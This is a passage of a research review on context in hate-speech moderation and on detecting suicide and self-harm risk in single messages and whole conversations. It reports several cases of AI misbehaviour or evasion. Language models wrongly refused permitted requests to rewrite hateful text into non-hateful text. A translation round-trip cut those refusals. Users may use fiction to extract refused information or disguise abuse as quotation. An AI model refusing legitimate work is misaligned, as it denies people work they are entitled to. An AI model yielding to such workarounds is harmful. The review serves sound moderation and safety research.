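| Small classifier trained on the tweets | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| The same classifier with background notes from Gemini | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Gemini wrote the notes from prompts containing each tweet and a request for neutral background on people, events and implied meanings. The prompts did not mention hate speech. The classifier did best when it received the tweet and the note as separate vectors. It scored 0.73 when they were joined into one passage, perhaps because the average note was more than four times as long as the average tweet.

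The improvement suggests that some of the classifier's errors came from missing knowledge. Gemini had that knowledge but scored lower when it classified the tweets itself. One likely reason is that the small classifier had trained on about 17,000 labelled tweets and could learn how these annotators applied the labels. The choice of model may also matter, since Brook and Markov chose Gemini 2.0 Flash for its speed and low cost. But stronger models have had trouble too. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work in which GPT-4o often misread hate expressed through metaphor.

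### What the previous comment adds

In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) asked two groups of crowd workers to label the same 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group read only the comment. The other also read the discussion's title and the comment being answered. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

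A change of 5.2% is large relative to the number of toxic comments, because most of the comments were harmless either way. The group with context called 16 comments toxic, and the group without it called only seven of those toxic. If the labels given in context are correct, a classifier that perfectly copied the group without context would be 95% accurate but have a recall of only 44%. The counts are small, and some of the 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement, since two groups with the same information would also disagree on some comments.

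The team then tested whether the parent comment helps classifiers. They had 20,000 more comments labelled, half of them in context. BERT's AUC was between 0.73 and 0.76 with or without the parent. Perspective's rose from 0.79 to 0.82 when the team attached the parent to the comment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pavlopoulos and colleagues reported no evidence that context helps. Their test was too small to rule out a modest benefit, because only 151 of the comments labelled in context were toxic, which left about 30 for each round of testing.

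For the follow-up, Xenos and colleagues used 10,000 comments, each of which ten annotators had already labelled without context. Five new annotators then labelled each comment alongside its parent comment. The yes-or-no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of comments. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%, so they concluded that context usually makes comments seem less toxic. They describe this as consistent with the 2020 study, but in that study more comments became toxic in context than became harmless.

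Part of the new pattern may come from the different numbers of annotators. If every annotator had a 3% chance of calling a comment toxic, with or without context, a group of ten would be more likely than a group of five to include at least one who did. By chance alone, the toxic share would fall for about 23% of comments and rise for about 14%. The change in yes-or-no labels is probably a better guide than the change in shares.

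The follow-up also suggests why context made so little difference to classifiers in the first study. Attaching the parent comment reduced Perspective's errors on comments where the toxic share had shifted by at least 20 percentage points, but these were so rare that the improvement did not show up in the overall result. Xenos and colleagues trained another BERT model to identify such comments without seeing the parent, and it reached an AUC of 0.80. A bare "NO!!", for example, obviously depends on what came before. A platform could use such a model to decide when a moderator should open the whole thread.

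Later results are mixed. Brook and Markov list studies in which article titles or earlier comments raised F1 by 2 to 6 points. They also describe a 2021 study by Menini and others in which showing annotators the conversation cut the share of posts they called abusive from 18% to 10%. Giving a classifier the same conversations made it less accurate.

In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026) trained four encoders on English and Danish replies, with and without the parent comment. The encoders had to detect hate speech and constructive speech and decide whether each reply agreed with its parent. Adding the parent comment raised the best encoder's average F1 over the three tasks only from 81.6 to 82.0. The separate F1 scores for hateful replies and for agreement are more informative.

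| Encoder | Hateful replies, no parent | Hateful replies, with parent | Agreement, no parent | Agreement, with parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large | 65 | 67 | 71 | 72 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 63 | 62 | 70 | 72 |
| Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa-base | 58 | 53 | 69 | 67 |
| mmBERT-base | 55 | 37 | 66 | 68 |

For mmBERT, adding the parent comment lowered F1 on hateful replies by 18 points, though its average over the three tasks rose slightly. More surprisingly, the parent raised agreement scores by two points at most, although a reply can only agree or disagree with something. Words such as "exactly" and "no" may reveal many of the answers without the parent. Still, the result suggests that these encoders made little use of it. They trained on only about 5,900 pairs, which may be too few to learn how a reply relates to its parent.

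### Harmless uses of harmful words

Context can also make hostile words harmless. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" uses the stereotype, while someone who replies that this claim "arises from medieval stereotypes" mentions it to reject it. The reply is counter-speech, which people write to challenge hateful or false statements.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements paired with expert replies to them. An ideal classifier would flag every statement and none of the replies.

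| Classifier | Hateful statements flagged | Counter-speech wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 22% | 24% |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 63% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 9% |

HateBERT flagged replies to hate speech about as often as the hate speech itself. GPT-4 did much better but still wrongly flagged one reply in eleven. Its error rate ranged from 12% for replies defending Jewish people to about 1% for those defending women.

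GPT-4 flagged 29% of the replies about hate that contained quotation marks and 7% of those that didn't, although quotation marks should help a classifier recognise a mention. The percentages imply that only seven of these replies had quotation marks and that GPT-4 flagged two of them. For replies about misinformation, where the sample was somewhat larger, the error rates were 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote others directly tend to repeat harsher language.

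Changing the prompt fixed much of the problem. The team explained the difference between use and mention, gave examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. GPT-4 then wrongly flagged 1.6% of counter-speech instead of 8.9%, while its recall on hateful statements fell only from 80% to 78%. It could evidently make the distinction already but had not applied it reliably. The team acknowledges that people could exploit the new prompt by disguising their own abuse as a quotation or a rebuttal.

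Classifiers also misjudge harmless text that contains no quotation. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that a classifier flagged "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong" as toxic. In a 2026 study of memes, also titled *Beyond Accuracy*, two models that process both images and text classified a harmless meme as hateful. Their outputs described its text as derogatory, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish".

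In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine language models to rewrite hateful text so that it was no longer hateful. The models often refused, especially when the original text attacked people for their nationality, religion or politics. They reacted to the hate in the original text even though the request was to remove it. Translating English text into Chinese, rewriting it in Chinese and translating it back greatly reduced the refusals.

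News reports and fiction raise the same difficulty. A reporter may need to print a threat that a politician received, and, as Xenos and colleagues point out, an actor in a play about a murder says things on stage that might be illegal elsewhere. In these cases the surrounding text often makes the purpose clear. Reclaimed slurs are harder to judge because the post may not show whether the writer belongs to the group the slur targets. A model that allowed every reclaimed use would also let through outsiders' use of the same words as insults.

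### Rules that differ between communities

Moderators on two sites can reach opposite verdicts on the same text and both be right. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about a painful sexual problem, which a health forum should allow even if other sites ban sexual topics. To test whether language models can adjust to different rules, they wrote four sets and applied each to the same 2,000 texts. Anything the rules didn't forbid was allowed. For example, the rules for shopping reviews banned all insults, while those for esports chat banned insults about gender but allowed ordinary trash talk.

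Six of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-v3.1, had average F1 scores of only 0.54 to 0.61 over the four sets of rules. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the scores by just 0.03 on average. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shopping rules but 0.51 under the esports rules. Dong and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models react to offensive words even when the rules permit those words.

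The precision figures are weak evidence for that explanation, because far fewer texts broke the esports rules than the shopping rules. The published category counts suggest that at least 30% of the texts broke the shopping rules and at most about 25% broke the esports rules. If the true shares were 40% and 20%, a model that caught 80% of violations and wrongly flagged 20% of permitted texts under both sets of rules would have a precision of 0.73 for shopping and 0.50 for esports, almost exactly what GPT-4.1 scored. GPT-4.1 may therefore have followed both sets of rules equally well, though not very well. A better test would use only texts that one set of rules forbids and another allows, and count how often the model changes its classification.

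A text can also break several rules at once, as when a comment uses a national stereotype to insult a politician. *GMP* uses a separate set of 1,400 texts to test whether models find every violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 0.79 when every label counted equally, but 0.54 when every category counted equally, because it did much worse on rare categories such as drug abuse. Missed violations matter when different violations need different responses. For example, a team that receives a comment labelled only as an insult may not notice that it also threatens someone.

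A language model merged simple texts into the benchmark's complex ones, so some combinations may be unnatural. Three other models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-v3.1 and GPT-4o, supplied the labels, and people decided only when all three disagreed. These three were also among the models tested, so the labels probably favoured them.

Longer reasoning had mixed results. When Dong and colleagues switched on DeepSeek-v3.1's reasoning mode, the share of violations it found in the texts with several problems fell from 86% to 63%. On the changing rules, reasoning raised DeepSeek's F1 from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55. Dong and colleagues recommend switching reasoning off for rule-based moderation, but DeepSeek's improvement on the changing rules is evidence against doing so everywhere.

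### What a larger model can and cannot fix

Larger language models have already reduced some of these errors. Still larger ones may help when the input contains the fact that determines whether the text is harmful and the model fails to use it, but probably not when the input lacks that fact.

A developer can tell these cases apart by giving a model the same sentence in two contexts, one where it is harmful and one where it is not. For example, "Keep the hell out" could be a reply to a newcomer's greeting or to a question about a film title. A model that flags both is not using the context, and a more capable model, better training or a clearer prompt may fix this. If the model gets both right but makes errors when the developer removes the earlier message, the errors come from missing information, and the limit of min(p, 1 − p) applies.

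Many of the failures above are failures to use context that the models were given. Dencker and colleagues' encoders had the parent comment, and the models in *GMP* had the rules. Letting one of the *GMP* models, Kimi K2, search the web raised its F1 on the changing rules only from 0.53 to 0.55, which suggests that missing facts were not its main problem. GPT-4's improvement on counter-speech shows that prompting alone can sometimes correct such a failure. The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

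When the information is missing, a larger model can only estimate p more accurately. It might estimate that 3% of the people who write "I can't do this any more" are in danger, not 10%, but it still can't identify which 3%. It might help to give the classifier the previous comment, the rules of the group and any earlier contact between two accounts, which platforms often store, although using people's private history reduces their privacy. The evidence may also be spread over a long conversation, as a later section explains.

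Other facts never reach the platform, such as a quarrel at school that morning or the tone in which two friends usually tease each other. A chatbot can at least ask the user what they meant, but a classifier that scans posted comments usually has to decide without asking.

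## Detecting self-harm and suicide risk in a single message

"I can't do this any more" is hard to classify because most people who write it are in no danger. Many messages about suicide are far more direct. OpenAI reported in 2025 that more than 1.2 million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim point out in *Beyond the Flag* (2026) that this scale rivals that of dedicated crisis services. Even when a message is direct, a system has to work out what kind of text it is and how urgent the danger is before it can respond well.

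### Eight kinds of text under one label

A single "self-harm" label can cover texts that need very different responses.

| Kind of text | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of past self-harm | "I used to hurt myself when I was at school" | Listen, and ask how the writer is now |
| Passive ideation | "I wish I could fall asleep and not wake up" | Supportive conversation and helpline details |
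| Planning | The writer has decided when and how to act | Immediate human help |
| Request for information | "What are the warning signs of suicide?" | Answer it, unless the answer could help someone cause harm |
| Encouragement of others | "Everyone would be happier if you were gone" | Remove it and offer the recipient support |
| Recovery story | "Three years since my attempt, and I'm glad I'm here" | Leave it up |
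| Fiction | "Mara told her sister that she wanted to die" | Usually nothing |
| Figure of speech | "This spreadsheet makes me want to die" | Nothing |

OpenAI's three self-harm categories cover stated intent, instructions, and general self-harm content, but the general category could still include both a recovery story and a passive wish to die. When a message encourages suicide, the recipient is the person in danger, and a helpline banner on the sender's screen doesn't reach them.

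The text of a question about suicide may not show whether it came from a student, a worried parent or someone at risk. Some people write fiction to talk about their own feelings, or to get information that a chatbot would otherwise refuse to give. A classifier would miss these people if it ignored all fiction, but flagging all fiction would mostly interrupt ordinary writers.

### Self-harm in a model's activations

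Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, studied how four small open models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, represent such posts internally. They trained a probe, the simplest kind of activation classifier, on each layer's vectors at the posts' last tokens. On 600 posts from the SH-Detection dataset, each model's best probe had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.97. On 400 posts from another dataset, X-Sensitive, the range was 0.70 to 0.82.

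The probes' errors on X-Sensitive included several of the kinds in the table. Most of the posts they missed used metaphors, referred to pop culture, or mentioned self-harm in a legal or news context. Most of their false alarms were posts by mental-health campaigners, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of somebody else's crisis. Some of the misses may reflect the labels. If a news item about self-harm counts as a self-harm post, a probe that detects only the writer's own distress will miss it, even though a crisis service might want exactly that kind of probe.

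The probes worked best at the last or second-to-last layer in every model. The team also calculated a single self-harm direction for each layer by subtracting the average vector of the other posts from that of the self-harm posts. They then measured how many standard deviations apart the two groups were along this direction. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the groups in SH-Detection were furthest apart at layer 14 of 28 (2.2 standard deviations), but the probe kept improving until layer 27. The probe can combine information from all of a vector's dimensions, while the single direction uses only the difference between the two averages.

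This difference was largest in Google's Gemma 3. Its probes were among the most accurate, but it had the smallest separation along the single direction, so its information about self-harm seems to be spread over many dimensions. The direction also changes across a model's layers. Directions from neighbouring layers were similar, with cosines of 0.76 to 0.92 (1 means identical), while those from the first and last thirds of a model had cosines of 0.14 to 0.38. Developers therefore can't expect a detector's direction from one layer to work at a distant one.

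### Policy labels and clinical severity

Clinicians often grade suicidal thoughts with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a structured set of questions. Its five levels are a wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide without details, thoughts that include a method but no intent, some intent to act, and intent with a specific plan. The scale records behaviour separately, including preparations and attempts.

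Krishnan and colleagues adapted the scale to single social media posts, where nobody can ask the writer follow-up questions. Their version has four levels, each with its own clinical response.

| Level | What the post contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, such as concern for a friend | Make sure that resources are available |
| Ideation | Hopelessness or a passive wish to die, without a plan | Direct engagement, a safety plan and scheduled follow-up |
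| Behavior | Active thoughts with signs such as urgency or consideration of a method | Prompt evaluation and help with making the surroundings safer |
| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a farewell or an immediate plan | Emergency care |

Grading a text instead of a person is hard. For example, the top level, read literally, could include a recovery story about an attempt many years ago, even though the writer may need no help.

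A policy label records whether a text belongs to a forbidden or sensitive category, while a clinical risk level estimates how much danger its writer is in. Urging a stranger towards suicide breaks most platforms' rules even if the writer is at no personal risk, and a quiet goodbye may break no rule even if the writer needs help within minutes. A classifier's score measures its confidence that a text fits a label, so raising the threshold doesn't necessarily pick out the people in most danger.

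Responding too strongly also does harm. Krishnan and colleagues mention unwarranted involuntary evaluations and the loss of a place where someone felt safe to talk. Either can deter a person from seeking help again. A company that treats every disclosure as an emergency will often cause these harms.

The clinical levels in *Beyond the Flag* record how a psychiatrist read one post, without an interview or any knowledge of what happened to its writer. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts only slightly better than chance. A classifier could therefore match clinicians' labels perfectly and still be poor at predicting who will attempt suicide.

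### Verily's comparison of three filters

Nelson and colleagues tested a product made by Verily, the health technology company that employs all but one of them. The product is a prompted language model that first detects whether a message describes a crisis and then classifies the type. The team compared it with OpenAI's omni-moderation and NVIDIA's NeMo guard model on 1,800 messages generated by language models. Half described crises, including suicide, abuse and psychosis, and the other half were routine health messages, such as those about appointments and bills. Two clinicians labelled the messages, with a kappa of 0.99.

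The published rates imply that 126 messages involved suicide and 1,674 did not. The results for suicide were:

| Filter | Recall | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 94.4% | 99.0% | 7 | 17 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 67.5% | 82.5% | 41 | 293 |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 76.2% | 51.8% | 30 | 807 |

The paper swaps the last two columns for OpenAI and NVIDIA. It lists 293 missed suicide messages for OpenAI, but there were only 126 suicide messages in total. A recall of 67.5% means OpenAI's classifier caught 85 of them and missed 41.

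The corrected false-alarm counts are still misleading. The three systems have different categories, so the team counted any flag from OpenAI or NVIDIA as a flag for suicide. If OpenAI's classifier flagged a message about abuse, that counted as a false alarm. It flagged one of the 900 routine messages, so the other 292 "false alarms" were messages about other crises. NVIDIA's model flagged 220 routine messages and 587 about other crises. On routine messages alone, specificity was 99.9% for OpenAI, 99.2% for Verily and 75.6% for NVIDIA.

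OpenAI's low recall is a more serious problem, especially since 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk directly. But the team used OpenAI's yes-or-no flag rather than its scores, and a lower threshold would probably have caught more of the 41.

Verily's filter also had advantages in this test. The paper's wording suggests that the developers used the same 1,800 messages to build it. The harmless messages, such as questions about bills, were easy to recognize because they are much less likely to resemble suicidal messages than song lyrics or exaggerated complaints are.

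A second test used 794 human-written messages from NVIDIA's Aegis collection, limited to suicide and self-harm.

| Filter | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Verily | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 90.7% | 88.6% |

This is the fairer comparison between Verily and OpenAI, though NVIDIA had trained its model on some of these messages. Verily's filter still had the highest recall, about 10 points above OpenAI's. But its false positive rate rose from 0.8% on the routine messages to 14.1% on these, and the three filters' specificities did not differ significantly.

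Simple systems can do well on real messages from a narrow setting. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a filter for messages to a US telehealth provider. The filter searched for keywords and then applied a small statistical model trained on 721 messages. On 102,471 messages from October 2022, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 66% for potential crises, which included domestic violence and threats to others. The median time before a crisis specialist saw such a message fell from 9 hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. Patients writing to their care provider probably describe a crisis more plainly than people do on social media, so the same filter might do worse elsewhere.

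### Can existing systems grade severity?

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether moderation classifiers and language models could recover their four levels. Over a week in May 2026 they collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, labelled every post.

OpenAI's classifier doesn't return severity levels, so the team combined its three self-harm scores and split the result into levels using three thresholds chosen by hand. They gave the language models a prompt by Kim that defined each level and included instructions to consider whether thoughts were passive or active, whether there was a plan, how urgent the situation was, and whether the post was about the writer or somebody else. The table gives the F1 for each level. The 0.28 and the 0.32 are calculated from the published averages and the other figures.

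| Level | Posts | OpenAI's classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 with Kim's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 127 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Ideation | 54 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Behavior | 123 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Attempt | 212 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Average (macro-F1) | 516 | 0.395 | 0.562 |

OpenAI's classifier put too many posts in the top level, including 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts. Claude did much better on the three lower levels, but it still gave 41% of posts the wrong level. Every system did worst on Ideation, perhaps because a single post often doesn't show whether hopelessness includes a wish to die.

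The results differ when the only question is whether a post belongs to one of the two higher risk levels. OpenAI's classifier had an F1 of 0.860, compared with 0.836 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But 65% of the posts were high-risk, so a program that called every post high-risk would score 0.787. GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5, both with the clinical prompt, scored below that, at 0.724 and 0.773. The prompt was therefore associated with better grading overall but not with better identification of high-risk posts. Every post came from a crisis forum, so the 0.860 doesn't measure how well OpenAI's classifier finds suicidal posts among ordinary ones.

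Krishnan and colleagues attribute the improvement in grading to "clinical framing", meaning the detailed definitions in the prompt. Their experiment can't establish this because it compares a moderation classifier without the definitions to general language models with them. They acknowledge that they also needed to test the same language models with a prompt that named the scale but defined nothing. Gemini 2.5 Flash's macro-F1 scores on three versions of the clinical prompt were within 0.02 of each other, so the exact wording seems to matter little once the definitions are included.

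Kim also wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels. He wrote the prompt before labelling any posts, so he could not have fitted it to the labels. However, a model that follows his prompt still has an advantage in matching his judgements. Two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 of the posts using his definitions and never differed from him by more than one level. This suggests that other clinicians can apply the definitions, though 20 posts are too few to show how reliable the remaining labels are.

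Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reason step by step lowered its macro-F1 on the Reddit posts from 0.562 to 0.435, but raised its accuracy from 72% to 77% on 405 single sentences written by a clinician. The Reddit posts were long and disorganised, and the team suggests that reasoning may have led the model away from the definitions, though this remains a guess with only two kinds of text to compare.

OpenAI's classifier did badly on the single sentences, with an F1 of 0.40 to 0.43 for the two higher levels. Krishnan and colleagues say that it rated low-risk sentences too highly, but to score 0.43 or less it must also have missed at least 18% of the high-risk sentences. A third of the sentences were high-risk, so flagging every sentence would have given an F1 of 0.50.

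### Indirect statements

In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called DeepSuiMind to test how language models respond to messages that only hint at suicidal thoughts. They paired each of several patterns that psychologists associate with suicidal thinking, such as all-or-nothing judgements and feeling detached from life, with a situation such as bereavement or unemployment. They then had a language model write messages based on these pairs without mentioning suicide directly, and kept the 1,308 that two annotators both judged to contain suicidal ideation.

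Eight language models replied to the messages, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was suitable. A suitable reply had to avoid making the person feel worse, offer more than general reassurance, and encourage them to seek support. The share of suitable replies ranged from 36% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 86% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Li and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to recognise implicit ideation, but they measured the quality of the replies, not detection. A model might recognise the danger and still reply poorly, or miss it and still give a kind reply that recommends seeing a friend. Another part of the experiment makes it doubtful that recognition was the main problem. The team told the models in advance that the person had expressed "existential concerns" and that they should respond carefully. This should have helped if the models had mainly been missing the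 hints, but the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight models, including from 61% to 34% for DeepSeek-R1. However, the warning reduced the share of very poor replies for seven models. It never mentioned suicide, so a clearer warning might have worked better.

Every message in DeepSuiMind is supposed to contain suicidal ideation, so the test can't measure false alarms. This matters more for hints than for direct statements, because many people who write about losing a job and feeling like a failure are not suicidal. A system could do well on DeepSuiMind by recommending professional help to everyone who sounded sad.

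The eight models are also old. Krishnan and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Kalinich and others tested 127 open models on tasks that included detecting suicidal ideation in messages written for the test. Newer and larger models did better, but additional training on mental-health or medical text did not reliably improve results.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested more recent chatbots, 14 of which were released between March 2025 and March 2026. The 112 invented psychiatric cases covered suicide risk and other conditions such as psychosis and eating disorders. Each chatbot received one message about a case and had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment.

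The chatbots chose too low a level in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, partly because the trials reuse the same few cases. In all 23, the chatbot recommended help within 24 to 48 hours and reported high confidence. It often recognised that the person was getting much worse, but cited the absence of a familiar warning sign, such as active suicidal intent, as a reason not to treat the case as an emergency.

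Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 overstated the urgency, and the chatbots chose the right level for only 20% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Some of these errors reflect real uncertainty. When 50 clinicians rated the same cases, pairs of them agreed only 63% of the time, with a kappa of 0.50.

These results show that recent chatbots usually recognise an emergency when somebody describes it fully. They are much weaker evidence of how well chatbots recognise hints, because every message contained all the facts needed for the decision, and the median length was 564 words. Newer versions weren't consistently better. In four comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same family, the share of emergencies recognised rose twice, fell once and stayed the same once.

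### When the helpline banner appears

A chatbot can give a sensible written answer while a separate safety feature fails. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the health service that OpenAI launched inside ChatGPT in January 2026. Their main experiment used 60 medical case descriptions. A separate test used seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts to see when a "Help is available" banner with a link to the US crisis line appeared.

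*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used two versions of each scenario, with and without medical measurements such as blood test results. The researchers ran each version 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 224 responses, according to the paper's supplement.

| Scenario | Names a method | Banner, with measurements | Banner, without measurements |
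|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts for several weeks | Yes | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| New parent short of sleep | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under stress | Yes | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After losing a job | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After antidepressants failed | No | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| While drinking alcohol | No | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | No | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

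Ramaswamy and colleagues emphasise that the banner appeared more often when the patient had not named a method, although naming one usually indicates greater danger. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, Mount Sinai, quotes one of them calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

The counts only weakly support that description. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient named a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not. One scenario accounts for all 16 in the first group, and another for 23 of the 25 in the second. The paper's text and supplement also differ on which scenarios name a method. The text includes the alcohol scenario, while the supplement lists the new-parent scenario instead. Neither triggered the banner, so the discrepancy doesn't change the totals.

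The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger. It appeared in only 41 of the 224 responses, although every patient described suicidal thoughts. In the first scenario, adding normal test results made it disappear in all 16 variants, even though normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. In the scenario about antidepressants, adding measurements made it appear more often. One possible explanation is that a classifier's score was close to its threshold, so unrelated text could push it either way, but the researchers could not see how OpenAI's system made the decision.

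The written answers were more consistent than the banner. In the first scenario, ChatGPT Health told every patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, whether or not the banner appeared. The physicians who set the standard accepted either that advice or emergency care.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompts did ask for a fixed format and told the chatbot not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, found that such instructions can change the results. They tested six other models on the four emergency cases behind the study's headline finding, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers with the original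 format, but in 50% when they replied freely to a more natural version of the message. All the free replies counted as underestimates recommended getting help the same day, which the scale ranked as less urgent than going to an emergency department immediately.

This is a good reason to treat the 52% with caution, but it doesn't explain the banner results, because the two versions of each scenario used nearly the same format and the banner still changed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health or its banner. However, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran their test within days of the launch, and OpenAI may have changed the system since.

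Anthropic's classifier triggers a helpline banner in Claude for both suicidal ideation and fiction about suicide or self-harm. An unnecessary banner does a novelist very little harm, so a low threshold makes sense. The same flag would be a poor reason to contact someone's family, because it doesn't separate a fictional character's thoughts from the user's own. A developer could test this banner as Ramaswamy and colleagues tested OpenAI's, by adding irrelevant details to a message and checking whether the banner still appears.

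### California's SB 243

According to Krishnan and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 243 requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal ideation to crisis services and to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and from July 2027 the companies must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

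A yes-or-no classifier can trigger a referral, but it is less clear whether it also counts as an evidence-based way of measuring suicidal ideation. Krishnan and colleagues argue that companies need to grade severity, because someone with a passive wish to die and someone with an immediate plan need different help. The phrase they quote from the law doesn't specify severity levels or a scale. A company that measured severity with OpenAI's moderation scores would have little evidence to support that choice, because those scores often put less severe posts in the top level. A prompted model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 would be easier to defend, but it also gave about two in five posts the wrong level.

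## Detecting risk that builds up over a conversation

A chatbot user may be at risk without ever sending a message that looks like an emergency. Over three weeks, they might mention sleeping badly, skipping a friend's birthday and feeling like a burden, and then ask who could take in their cat for good. These four messages are much more worrying together, but a classifier that scores each one separately could reasonably give them all low scores, because most people who send any one of them are in no danger.

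### Weak signs and false alarms both add up

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, the probability that a person is at risk divided by the probability that they aren't. If 1% of users are at risk, the odds for a random user are 1 to 99, or 0.0101. A message that is one and a half times as common among people at risk as among other people multiplies the odds by 1.5. If r is this multiplier for each message, then

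odds after n messages = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

One such message raises the risk from 1% to 1.5%, which is below any sensible threshold for flagging. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or 57.7. The odds are then 0.58, and the probability is 0.58 / 1.58, or 37%.

This calculation assumes that the messages are independent, so that each one adds new information, but ten complaints about the same breakup largely repeat one another. If they carry only as much information as three independent messages, the risk is 3.3%. A system that ignores this overlap will overstate the risk for anyone who keeps returning to one subject, as people in ordinary distress often do.

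False alarms also accumulate. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless messages. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless chat of 500 messages is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.39

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless messages, and these errors are independent. A system that flags a chat whenever any message is flagged would then flag 39% of harmless 500-message chats, but only 2% of harmless 20-message chats. To reduce the figure for the long chats to 1%, the classifier could make only one false alarm in every 50,000 messages. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster, since a novelist may cause several in one evening, so they affect fewer chats. But even if they always came in groups of five, the system would still flag about 10% of the long chats.

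### Four ways to combine scores

The simplest method is to judge a chat by its highest score. This catches a single clear statement, but it ignores weak signs however many there are, and it produces more false alarms as chats get longer.

A running total adds up the evidence from every message. Programs usually add the logarithms of the multipliers, which gives the same result as multiplying the odds. Harmless messages have to lower the total slightly, or every long chat would eventually reach the threshold. But then months of homework questions can hide a crisis. If each homework message multiplies the odds by 0.99, 400 of them multiply the odds by 0.018, which almost exactly cancels the ten weak signs. A common solution is to stop the total from falling below zero:

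new total = max(0, old total + log r)

Under this rule, harmless messages can cancel earlier warning signs but can't offset later ones.

A sliding window uses only the most recent messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) used a small one to study 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched descriptions such as "expresses suicidal thoughts". The researchers usually counted a score of 7 or more as a match, but required 9 for the categories about harm to reduce false alarms. The model agreed with human annotators (a kappa of 0.57) nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.61).

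That four-message window suited the team's purpose of describing individual messages. It would be a poor way to track a person's risk over time, because the logs average more than 20,000 messages per person and such a short window can't connect today's message with one from last month.

The remaining method is to give a language model the whole transcript and ask for one judgement. The model can recognise that dark passages belong to a story, or that an ordinary question means something different after someone has said they feel hopeless. It can also miss a single remark among hundreds. Repeated checks take a lot of computation. A chat of 500 messages with 50 tokens each has 25,000 tokens, but a model that rereads everything after each new message processes 6.3 million. Rereading after every 20 messages reduces this to 325,000 but may delay detection.

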